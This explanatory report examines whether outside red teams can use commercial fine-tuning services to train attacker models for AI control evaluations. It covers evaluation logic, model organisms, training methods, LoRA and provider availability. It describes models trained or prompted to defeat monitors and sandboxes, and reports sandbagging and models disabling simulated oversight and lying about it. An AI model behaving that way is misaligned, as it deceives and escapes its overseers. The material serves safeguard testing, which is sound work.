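# Fine-tuning APIs as partial weight access for outside red teams in AI control evaluations

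## What is a control evaluation, and why would its red team train a model?

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model prevent harm even if the model tries to cause it. The safeguards might include a second model that reads the first one's output, a sandbox that restricts what the model can access, or a person who approves certain actions. To run the test, someone has to supply a model that deliberately misbehaves about as skilfully as the future systems the safeguards will have to contain.

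An AI company can build such a model in-house, but an outside group that wants to check the company's claims usually can't. It reaches the most capable models, often called frontier models, through an application programming interface (API), which lets it send text to the company's servers and get text back. The company keeps the weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets. Anyone with the weights can run and retrain the model freely. An outsider with only the API can ask the model to act as an adversary, but it may not do this well. Some companies sell a middle level of access through a fine-tuning service, which trains a copy of the company's model on a customer's data and keeps the resulting weights. Outside groups need to know whether that is enough to build a credible adversary.

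A few outside evaluators now get more than API access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to the model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* of 15 October 2026. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, whose access can include versions of a model saved during its training, as the newsletter thezvi reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The companies choose these partners themselves, and other outside evaluators still have only the API.

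### The red team and its attacker

AI control is a young field, and its vocabulary has not settled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the field as nascent, and its long glossary has no entry for "control evaluation". Google DeepMind's general safety report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines the term and describes the red team's role in the test.

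Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would have to combine for people to lose control of an AI system: the system has the capabilities to undermine oversight, it has a propensity to use them that way, and its deployment environment gives it the opportunity. A control evaluation assumes the propensity, so evaluators don't have to establish whether the model would act against its developer, which is hard to determine. They examine what would happen if it did.

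"Red team" has a broader meaning elsewhere in AI safety. Bengio and colleagues use it for people who search a system for vulnerabilities, often by looking for inputs that make a model behave badly. In a control evaluation, the red team supplies and strengthens the attacker model, which plays the adversary, in order to defeat the safeguards. Getting the model to misbehave is only the first step. The attacker model's behaviour, whether it comes from a prompt or from training, is called its attack policy. One model can follow many attack policies, some much better than others, so it matters which one the red team ends up with.

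H(S, π) is the rate at which harm gets past safeguards S when the attacker follows attack policy π. A developer wants to know the highest value of H over every policy that a real misbehaving model might follow, but the red team measures H only for the one policy it managed to build. If a real misbehaving model could follow that policy, the measured rate is at most the worst-case rate.

So the two possible results carry different weight. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 40 attacks in 100 succeed. Then the safeguards have a serious hole, and it hardly matters how the red team made its attacker. Suppose instead that 2 in 100 succeed. Perhaps the safeguards are good. Perhaps the attacker was clumsy, or declined to attack in most of the runs. The figure alone can't separate these explanations, and the reassuring one is the one that a company would like to publish. (Sampling error adds a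 further difficulty, which is a matter of statistics and separate from the attacker's quality.)

Evaluators of misuse risk face a similar worry, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends giving their red teams extra advantages because real attackers may try harder than the testers did. The same reasoning applies to control. If the red team's attacker is far stronger than any model the safeguards will face, adequate safeguards will look inadequate, and the developer will add protection it doesn't need. That mistake seems less serious than underestimating the attacker, at least where the potential harm is severe.

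### Attacker models and model organisms

A model organism serves a different purpose from a red team's model, though the two are easy to confuse. It is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can study the flaw or try to detect it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve as stand-ins for organisms that are harder to study. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) credits Hubinger and colleagues with the approach. The plan is to produce one component of a feared failure under artificial conditions, then make the conditions more realistic step by step, relying less and less on deliberate training to produce the flaw.

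*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies whether certain training procedures amplify or suppress bad behaviour, using models with deliberately planted flaws. It explains that when misalignment arises naturally, the ground truth is often unknown and other causes are hard to rule out. For one of these models, the training data contained only conversations in which users gave correct answers and the model confirmed them. The researchers then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers. Because they had written the data, they knew exactly what behaviour to look for and where it had come from.

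*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three criteria for a good model organism. The organism should reliably show the flaw when the trigger is present. It should keep the general abilities of the model it came from. And its outputs and internal activity should look natural, with no obvious trace of the training that would make the flaw trivially easy to find. Earlier work mostly stopped at the first criterion. All eleven earlier projects tabulated in the paper measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. This omission matters because organisms that match on the first criterion can differ on the second. In one pair, both showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time, but one answered everyday questions normally and the other fell into repeating itself.

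Unlike a model organism, an attacker model should be as strong as possible, and the red team need not know in advance exactly how it will misbehave. Some of the organisms that Wang and colleagues re-examined were built on a model with about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but they were still useful for comparing methods of looking inside a model. Testing safeguards against an attacker that small would give almost no evidence about whether they can hold a frontier system. Naturalness also matters less for its own sake in an attacker. Lost ability is a problem for both kinds of model, since even an attacker with bad intentions poses little threat if it can no longer write working code.

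The provider may struggle to tell the two projects apart, since either can begin with a customer uploading examples of a model behaving badly.

### Three ways to get an attacker

Prompting is the method that takes the fewest resources. The red team writes instructions that describe the situation, the safeguards and the harmful goal, then revises them after seeing what the model does. The model's owner only has to provide ordinary API access and permission to use it for this purpose. If the model refuses, the owner can supply a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

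Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. The red team collects examples of the attack it wants, and training adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. The owner must either hand over the weights or run the training on the red team's behalf, as a fine-tuning service does. The red team must already have good attacks for the model to imitate. If its examples are mediocre, the attacker will probably be mediocre too, although it may be more dependable than one produced by a prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, has much the same requirements for both parties.

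In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts the task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write down the best attack beforehand, because the model can discover it during training. RL requires the most from the model's owner, because the model has to act repeatedly in an environment that resembles the test, including its safeguards, and its weights have to change between rounds of attempts. A red team that has the weights can arrange this itself, but otherwise it depends on what the owner will run. Some providers sell a restricted form, reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), in which the customer supplies the prompts and a grader, the program or model that scores each answer.

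### Is prompting enough?

There is a respectable case that prompting is enough for a red team. Frontier models follow long, detailed instructions well, and a prompt can contain everything the red team has worked out about the safeguards. Revising a prompt takes minutes. Prompting also leaves the model's abilities intact, whereas narrow training can damage them, as it did in the model organism that kept repeating itself. Instructions have already produced adversarial behaviour in the laboratory without any training. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, and made false statements about having done so when confronted.

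Outside red teams may have another reason to prompt a model instead of training one. They may be able to prompt the newest model but not train it, and a strong model that has only been prompted could well be a better attacker than a weak one that has been trained.

Most of the reasons for doubt concern how to interpret a failed attack. A clean measurement would compare how often prompted and trained versions of the same model succeed against the same safeguards. Without that comparison, the argument relies on inference from other kinds of tests.

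Refusals are the most obvious problem with prompting. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to sabotage something while avoiding detection is a clear example. When the model refuses, no harm occurs, and a careless evaluator counts this as a success for the safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about capability tests, where guardrails on the public version of a model can hide what it can do. It suggests querying helpful-only models, and reading a model's written reasoning to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Neither involves training, so a willing owner could largely remove this objection to prompting, but it still applies on the ordinary public API.

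A model can also comply but do the task badly. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after being told that high scores would bring restrictions on their deployment. They call performance below a model's real ability "sandbagging", and add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. It is uncertain how far this applies to control evaluations, because there the red team openly asks for the bad behaviour. But half-hearted attacks would be hard to spot in the results, because they would look like attacks that the safeguards had defeated. Training on outcomes discourages weak attempts directly, because they score badly and so become rarer. Training by imitation does so less directly, by showing the model what a full attempt looks like.

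Training also gives a model practice. A prompted model starts the task afresh each time, apart from any notes the red team gives it. It may understand in general how oversight works and still judge badly what it can get away with in a particular setting. Training on thousands of scored attempts could improve that judgment. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements in AI capabilities come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and reinforcement learning is one of those techniques. Attacking safeguards is probably like other skills in that instructions alone can't bring it out in full.

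How much this doubt matters depends on which model the attacker stands in for. A prompted attacker that doesn't refuse might be a fair substitute for a model that turns against its developer without ever having practised on these safeguards. But it probably understates the danger from a model that has already had practice because its ordinary training included long stretches of similar work. The second case looks more realistic, since developers train their models heavily on coding and other work of the kind they later deploy them for.

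The closest evidence comes from dangerous capability tests, where evaluators try to find the most harmful thing a model can do. Charnock and colleagues note that results from querying alone depend heavily on the evaluator's elicitation techniques, the methods used to draw out a model's best performance. They argue that fine-tuning on custom data gives a more reliable upper bound. This doesn't prove the same for control, but in both cases evaluators have to infer the most a model could do from what they observe it doing.

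Prompting is still useful. If a prompted attacker gets past the safeguards, the red team has shown that they can be beaten and doesn't need to train a model. Training is worthwhile when the prompted attacks fail and somebody wants to conclude that the safeguards are sound.

### Where a fine-tuning service sits

Evaluators sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they also get some of the model's internals or some training functions. With white-box access, they can inspect and alter the whole model. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues complain about this, as do Tlaie and Farrell (2025) in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

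A commercial fine-tuning service gives customers access that falls between black-box and white-box. They can change the weights, which no black-box user can do, but they can't see them. The provider decides which training methods to offer and which data to accept. Tlaie and Farrell class tests that involve fine-tuning as "light-grey-box", towards the white-box end of their scale. Charnock and colleagues are less consistent. At one point in their text they count the ability to fine-tune as part of white-box access, but in their table of access methods they put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box and reserve white-box for evaluators who can write their own loss function, the formula whose value training tries to reduce.

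The table's division is more useful here because it separates choosing the data from choosing how the model learns from it. Its grey-box entry also specifies "unfiltered" fine-tuning, so a provider that screens its customers' training data offers less than that entry describes.

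## What does a hosted fine-tuning service let an outsider do?

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads a file of example conversations and, once training finishes, sends prompts to the tuned copy of the model through the API. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all sold supervised fine-tuning this way, although OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers.

Training a harmless model organism takes the same steps as training an attacker model, so a harmless example illustrates them equally well. Suppose a research group wants an assistant that mentions quinces whenever a user's message contains the word "lighthouse" and otherwise behaves like the original model.

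### One job from start to finish

The group starts by writing a training file in JSONL (JSON Lines), a plain-text format with one record per line. Each record holds one conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a label that marks it as standing instructions from the system, a question from the user, or an answer from the assistant. In 250 of the group's 500 conversations, the user mentions a lighthouse and the assistant works a quince into its answer. In the other 250, neither lighthouses nor quinces come up. Without these, the model could learn to talk about quinces all the time. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* contains a similar warning about refusals. If 60% of the example answers are refusals but only 5% should be, the trained model will probably refuse too often.

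The group doesn't have to write all this by hand. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer can prompt a larger model until its answers are good enough, then save them as training data for a smaller one. The group should also keep some conversations out of the file so that it can test the model on prompts that weren't in the training data.

OpenAI recommends repeating the best-performing instructions in every training example. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* advises keeping the same system message after training, since the model might perform worse under a different one. This suits a company with a single product, but a model organism that shows its flaw under only one system message is less useful for research. A red team might therefore vary the system messages and accept that it will need more examples.

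Suppose the conversations average 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the group chooses three epochs, which are complete passes through the data. Google Cloud, the Google division that sells tuning of the company's Gemini models, counts training tokens by multiplying the size of the dataset by the number of epochs. On that count the job comes to

500 × 400 × 3 = 600,000 training tokens.

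OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists training at $25 for GPT-4.1 and $5 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and the price tracker CostBench lists the $25 rate as per million tokens. The job would cost about $15 on the larger model or $3 on the smaller one. Writing and checking the examples will almost certainly cost the group more than training on them.

Next, the group uploads the file. Microsoft automatically checks that it is valid JSONL, has the right text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. Providers separately screen for harmful content. The group then creates a job by naming the base model, the uploaded file and the training method. The job may wait in a queue, and training takes minutes to hours. In a sample record published by OpenAI, a tiny job of 1,700 training tokens finished about 15 minutes after it was created.

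At the end of each epoch the service saves a checkpoint, a complete working version of the model at that stage of training. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three, so the group can use every checkpoint from its three-epoch job. The earlier ones are useful because too much training can make a model memorise its examples instead of learning the general pattern. The group might find that the version after two epochs mentions quinces reliably and still answers other questions well, while the final version has started to repeat phrases from the training file.

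Providers differ in how they make the finished model available. OpenAI gives it an ID, which the customer puts in a request in place of an ordinary model's name. Microsoft requires a separate deployment step and charges an hourly hosting fee while the model is live, even if nobody uses it. It removes a deployment after 15 days without use, but the customer can deploy the trained model again. In Google's service, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, each checkpoint can have its own endpoint, the address to which the customer sends prompts.

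Querying a tuned model costs more than querying the original. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for tuned GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* lists $2 and $8 for the untuned model. The difference hardly matters for the quince organism, because a thousand test prompts of 200 tokens each, with answers of the same length, would cost $3. A control evaluation uses far more tokens, because the attacker may read tens of thousands of tokens of code and instructions in each run, and there may be hundreds of runs.

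### What the training minimises

The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. The standard formula is

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ mᵢₜ log p(yᵢₜ | cᵢₜ; θ)

The parameters that training can change are θ. The index i runs over the conversations in the file, and t over the token positions in each one. The token at position t of conversation i is yᵢₜ, and cᵢₜ is everything before it in that conversation. The model, with its current parameters, assigns probability p(yᵢₜ | cᵢₜ; θ) to that token given that context. The mask mᵢₜ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce, normally the assistant's answers, and 0 for the rest. M is the number of tokens for which mᵢₜ is 1, so L is an average over those tokens. The minus sign makes the loss positive, because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative.

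Suppose the untrained model gives "quince" a probability of 0.02 at the point in an answer where the word should come. That token contributes −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution falls to about 0.1. Training covers every token in every answer, moving the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss.

The formula counts every token equally, so the provider's progress reports can be misleading. Microsoft reports the loss and the percentage of tokens the model predicted correctly, for the training data and for a validation file if the customer supplies one. If "quince" is one token in a 200-token answer, a model could get it wrong every time and still have an accuracy of 99.5% by getting the other 199 right. The group has to query the model and count for itself how often "quince" appears.

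The same limitation is more serious for an attacker model. The formula has no term for whether an attack worked, so a low loss is not evidence of a strong attacker.

### LoRA and the size of the change

Changing all of a model's weights for each customer would be expensive, so Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters.

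Much of a language model consists of matrices, large grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA

W contains the original weights and stays fixed. Training changes only B and A, which are new, small matrices. The tuned model uses W′ in place of W. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67.1 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 trained parameters, about 0.4% as many as W.

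The product BA is the same size as W, so LoRA can change every number in W, but not independently. Multiplying an input by A reduces its 8,192 numbers to 16, and multiplying those by B expands them to 8,192 again. Everything that training adds at that point in the model has to pass through those 16 numbers. The rank is how many of these intermediate numbers there are, and a higher rank allows a more complicated change.

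The rank of 16 is only an illustration, since providers disclose little about the ranks they use. Microsoft says it uses LoRA but gives no rank. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning gives no rank either, and doesn't say whether OpenAI uses LoRA. Google Cloud lets customers choose an "adapter size" of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only up to 8 for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adapter size is probably the rank, although Google Cloud says only that it influences the number of trainable parameters. If it is the rank, the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro would allow 131,072 trained parameters for a matrix of the size in the worked example, half as many as at rank 16.

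A low-rank adapter is very likely enough to teach a model a habit as simple as mentioning a fruit. It is less clear whether one is enough to train an attacker that must behave well on most tasks and misbehave skilfully on a few. Google Cloud advises that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training. It also says, in its overview of tuning methods, that full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, may achieve higher quality on highly complex tasks. This is general product advice, not a measurement of attack skill, but it gives a red team some reason to doubt that a weak attacker trained through a service is the best the model could do.

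### Settings and limits

Customers can adjust a few training settings, usually called hyperparameters. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* allows between 1 and 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. OpenAI suggests adding one or two if the model doesn't follow the examples closely enough, and removing one or two if its answers become too alike. A red team might need to remove epochs, since a model that attacks the same way in every run tests the safeguards against only that attack.

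Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update to its parameters. OpenAI allows 1 to 256. Microsoft's automatic setting is 0.2% of the training examples, which for the quince file means one example at a time and 1,500 updates over three epochs. A batch size of 50 would give only 30 updates, but each would be less erratic because it averages over more examples.

The learning rate determines how far each update moves the parameters, and customers can set only a multiplier for it. Microsoft applies the multiplier to the rate from the model's original training and suggests trying values between 0.02 and 0.2. Google Cloud applies it to its own recommended rate, with a default of 1. The same multiplier can therefore produce quite different learning rates on the two services, and customers don't see the underlying rate on either.

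A seed fixes the random choices made during training. According to Microsoft, repeating a job with the same seed and settings should give the same model, with rare exceptions. If the group changes the seed and the quince habit appears with one seed but not with four others, the result was partly luck. Those five jobs would cost only $75 on GPT-4.1. Google's list of tuning parameters includes neither a seed nor a batch size.

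Microsoft and OpenAI also let customers give each assistant message a "weight" of 0 or 1, which is unrelated to the model's weights. It sets the switch m in the loss formula for the whole message. A message with a weight of 0 stays in the conversation as context, but the model isn't trained to imitate it. The red team could use this to train on only the few messages that matter in a long record of an attacker at work.

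Finally, a customer can continue training a model it has already tuned. OpenAI accepts a tuned model as the starting point for a new job, and so does Microsoft, though only for the OpenAI models it hosts. Google Cloud also accepts individual checkpoints from Gemini models tuned on or after 11 July 2025 (*Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*). The group could add examples of a missed case without starting again, or go back to an earlier checkpoint if the last round of training made the model worse.

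The limits on the amount of data are generous. OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least 10 examples, though Microsoft says that so few won't noticeably influence the model's answers. OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples, while Google recommends at least 100 to 500. Google accepts files of up to 1 GB and 10 million text examples. The quince file would be roughly 1 MB, far below Microsoft's 512 MB limit.

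### Tool calls and long transcripts

Frontier models increasingly work as agents that use tools to run code, search files or send messages. An attacker model in a control evaluation often has to do the same, so a service that trained models only on conversation would be of limited use to a red team.

Training examples can contain tool calls, at least on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's sample file has ten questions about the weather in different cities. The assistant responds to each question by calling a weather function with the city and temperature unit, instead of writing an answer. Each example also describes the available tools and the inputs they need. A red team could put its attacker's actions in the same format.

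Supervised training doesn't require any tool to run, however. The model learns to write the tool call in the example, regardless of what that call would have done. If a recorded attack depended on a file that doesn't exist in the test environment, the model may still learn to request it.

The length limit on each example is a tighter constraint than the limit on total data. OpenAI allows 65,536 tokens per example for GPT-4.1 and cuts off the end of anything longer. A record of an agent's work on a large coding task can easily exceed that, and the lost part may contain the action the red team wanted to teach. Google's limit for the Gemini 2.5 models is twice as high, at 131,072 tokens. Red teams can shorten or split their records, but then the model trains on fragments of tasks it will later have to complete in full.

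Tuning can also reduce the context a model can use at inference. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4.1, while the ordinary model has a context window of 1,047,576. On those figures, a tuned attacker has about an eighth of the original's context. Google's tuned models keep the base model's limit.

Google's supervised tuning has another drawback for this purpose. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which Google calls thinking. Google Cloud says supervised tuning omits this process, and recommends setting the thinking budget to zero or its lowest value for tuned tasks. This handicaps an attacker that has to plan several steps ahead.

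### How this compares with holding the weights

Someone who holds the weights can do everything described so far and can also change the training procedure. The job form in OpenAI's documentation accepts three training methods (supervised, DPO and reinforcement) and has no field for a custom loss function. The quince group might want to add a penalty that grows as the model's answers to ordinary questions drift from the original's, which would protect the general abilities that a good model organism should keep. The nearest substitute on a service is to put more ordinary conversations in the training file and hope they have the same effect.

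Researchers who study a model's internals lose the most, because a service doesn't return activations or gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass through the model as it processes text, and gradients show how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Wang and colleagues want a model organism to look natural on the inside as well as in its outputs, but a customer who built one on a service could check only the outputs. Similarly, only the provider could run a control evaluation whose safeguards include a monitor that reads the attacker's activations.

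Privacy matters more than usual when the red team is testing the provider's own safeguards. The training file contains examples of the attacks the red team considers most promising, and the provider has it before the evaluation begins. OpenAI's Responses API, through which customers can query a tuned model, also stores the model's answers for 30 days by default. A contract could forbid the provider's safeguard team from looking at any of this, but the red team would have trouble confirming that nobody had looked.

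Outside red teams may also have trouble repeating the test later. OpenAI already lists GPT-4.1 as deprecated, and once it retires a base model, the models tuned from it are no longer available. Another group could then read the published result and obtain the training file, but it couldn't run the attacker.

The service still has one large advantage because it may offer a more capable model than any whose weights an outsider can download. The red team also doesn't need the hardware and engineering to train a large model itself. The table lists what the red team gives up in exchange.

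| | Hosted fine-tuning service | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Custom loss | No; the customer picks from the provider's methods | Any formula the team can program |
| Gradients | No; the customer sees only summary figures such as loss and accuracy | Full access |
| Activations | No | The team can record and alter them |
| Choice of layers | No; Google offers a choice of adapter size but not of where the adapter goes | The team decides which parts of the model to train |
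| Merging separately trained models | No; the nearest option is to continue training one tuned model on new data | Possible for models with compatible structures |
| Permanent copy | No; access ends when the provider retires the base model | Yes |
| Privacy from the provider | No; the provider receives the training file and every query | Yes, on the team's own hardware |

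## Which models can outsiders still train?

The main advantage of a fine-tuning service is access to a more capable model than any an outsider can download, but this advantage had faded by December 2026. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers and is closing the service to existing ones. Microsoft's schedule limits fine-tuning of most of the OpenAI models it hosts to existing customers. Google's service for its Gemini models looks like the clearest option for new customers, but the newest models known to accept tuning date from mid-2025. The only public way to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude was through Amazon, which offered it for a small model from 2024.

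The table shows which models outsiders could train at the start of December 2026. Microsoft's dates come from its June 2026 schedule, and the Google row comes from December 2025 documentation, so either company may have changed its terms since.

| Provider and model | Release date | Method | Who is eligible | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | SFT, DPO | Active existing customers | Training 6 January 2027 (possibly 15 December 2026); use 14 January 2027 |
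| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | SFT, DPO | Nobody | 23 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | RFT | Nobody | 23 October 2026 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4.1, mini and nano | 14 April 2025 | SFT, DPO | Existing customers | Training 14 April 2027 at the earliest; use 14 October 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | August and July 2024 | SFT | Existing customers | Training 1 April 2027 at the earliest; use 1 October 2027 |
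| Microsoft: o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | RFT | Existing customers | Training 16 April 2027 at the earliest; use 16 October 2027 |
| Microsoft: GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | RFT | Customers whom Microsoft admits | No date for tuned versions; the base model retires 6 February 2027 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Mid-2025 | SFT | Google Cloud customers | None given |
| Amazon: Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | SFT | Amazon cloud customers at launch; unconfirmed now | Unconfirmed |
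| Tinker: open-weight models such as Inkling | July 2026 for Inkling | SFT, RL | Tinker customers | None for weights already downloaded |

### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI told its customers on 7 May 2026 that it would close self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers start jobs without negotiating access. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three steps. From 7 May, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer create one. From 2 July, OpenAI also excluded organisations that hadn't queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can no longer train models.

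The 60-day rule suits companies better than researchers. A company with a tuned model in a product queries it every day. A research group that trained an attacker model in January, finished its experiments in March and spent the spring writing them up would have lost the right to train another by July.

The last date is somewhat uncertain. On 18 November, OpenAI still gave it as 6 January, but TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a migration guide published on 1 December, gives 15 December. OpenAI is the better authority on its own service, though the guide is newer. A team that is still eligible would be safer submitting its last job by the earlier date, 15 December.

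Two tunable models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, had already shut down. OpenAI scheduled them, along with the versions customers had tuned from them, to shut down on 23 October 2026. TecAdmin reports that o4-mini shut down that day. By November, OpenAI had removed both models from its list of upcoming retirements, which is consistent with GPT-4.1 nano having shut down on schedule too.

Losing o4-mini mattered more for red teams. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that it was the only OpenAI model customers could train with reinforcement learning, and that supervised fine-tuning was limited to the GPT-4.1 models. If so, reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI ended in October, more than two months before the official end of training.

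On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, together with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is three months' notice, while OpenAI's policy is to give at least six for generally available models. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice.

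A tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model, so an attacker trained on GPT-4.1 on 6 January would work for eight days. Training by 15 December would give the team 30 days to check the attacker's general abilities, run the attacks and investigate odd results. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date through its sales team.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, but only for querying. According to Digital Matters, there is no OpenAI base model left on which to retrain fine-tunes. The software company Tessl (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed it won't add models to its fine-tuning service during the wind-down.

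### Microsoft's longer schedule

Microsoft hosts OpenAI models on its Azure cloud and sets its own retirement schedule for them, with separate dates for the end of training and the end of use. It scheduled the ordinary GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, but existing customers can continue training it until at least 14 April 2027 and can use their tuned versions until 14 October 2027. A red team with an eligible account could therefore keep a GPT-4.1 attacker running for nine months after OpenAI's service shuts it down.

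Outsiders may struggle to get an eligible account. For models it has deprecated, Microsoft counts a customer as existing only if their Azure subscription, the account under which they run and pay for services, has already deployed that specific version of the model. A new subscription doesn't qualify just because another in the same organisation does. If Microsoft applies the same test to training, it could refuse a university laboratory that opens a new subscription, even if another department's old one still qualifies.

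Microsoft extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, explaining that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through their tuned versions. Its blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), gave newcomers until 31 March to become fine-tuning customers for the two models and said that Microsoft would be the only provider still tuning them from April. Use of the tuned models was then due to end on 31 March 2027, but by June Microsoft had moved the date to 1 October 2027. Outside researchers may benefit from further extensions, but these will probably depend on how many businesses still rely on the models.

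Azure offers a wider range of fine-tuning methods than OpenAI. *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025) announced DPO for the whole GPT-4.1 family on Azure, so existing customers can train on preferences as well as examples. They can also still use RFT on o4-mini, which OpenAI has shut down. As recently as April 2026, Microsoft was making that training cheaper and offering it in more regions.

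Microsoft also has the newest closed model on the list. Its *Showing tag results for reinforcement fine-tuning*, an index of developer posts, describes reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) for GPT-5 in May 2026 as "gated GA". GA stands for general availability, the stage after a preview, but "gated" means that only customers Microsoft approves can use the service. RFT seems well suited to building an attacker, because Microsoft says it can teach the model to call a customer's tools while it reasons. To get approval, an outside group might have to explain that it wants to train a model to misbehave.

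Microsoft's June list of end dates for tuned models doesn't include GPT-5. Microsoft will retire the base model on its platform on 6 February 2027, and its general rule is to keep training open at least until then. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on its own API on 11 December 2026.

### Google and Anthropic

In December 2025, Google Cloud listed five Gemini models for supervised fine-tuning: 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. It listed no Gemini 3 models. After OpenAI's May announcement, Tessl wrote that Google still offered managed tuning of Gemini to enterprise customers, but didn't say which versions. The 2.5 models are therefore the newest Gemini models with good evidence that customers can fine-tune them, although Google may have added others during 2026.

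Google doesn't restrict the service to customers who have used it before. By default, every project can run at least one tuning job at a time, and customers have to request a higher quota to run more. A red team comparing four versions of its training data might have to train on them one after another, which is slow but workable. Google also excludes tuning from its service guarantees, so a team working to a deadline can't count on the service being available.

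Outside customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the most compact of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosting AI models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* announced the service and called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. At launch, customers could train the model only in Amazon's Oregon region.

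The limits were tight for an attacker model. Each training example had to be under 32,000 tokens, about half of what OpenAI allows for GPT-4.1, and the training and validation files together could contain at most 10,000 examples. Customers also had to buy reserved capacity before they could query the finished model, which would make a small research project more expensive than on a service that charges only for tokens.

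It is unclear whether outsiders can still fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock. Tessl lists managed tuning of Claude on Bedrock among the options still available after OpenAI's announcement, but it doesn't name the model, and a software vendor's blog is weak evidence about Amazon's service. A team should confirm that Amazon will accept a new Claude 3 Haiku job before relying on it.

### The distance to the current flagships

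Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its most capable model for demanding professional work and advanced coding (Malik, *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage*). Outsiders can query these models but can't train them through any of the services in the table.

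| Provider | Newest tunable model | Current flagship | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | 19 months |
| Microsoft, existing customers | o4-mini (April 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 19 months |
| Microsoft, with approval | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 15 months |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November 2026) | About 17 months |
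| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) | About 32 months |

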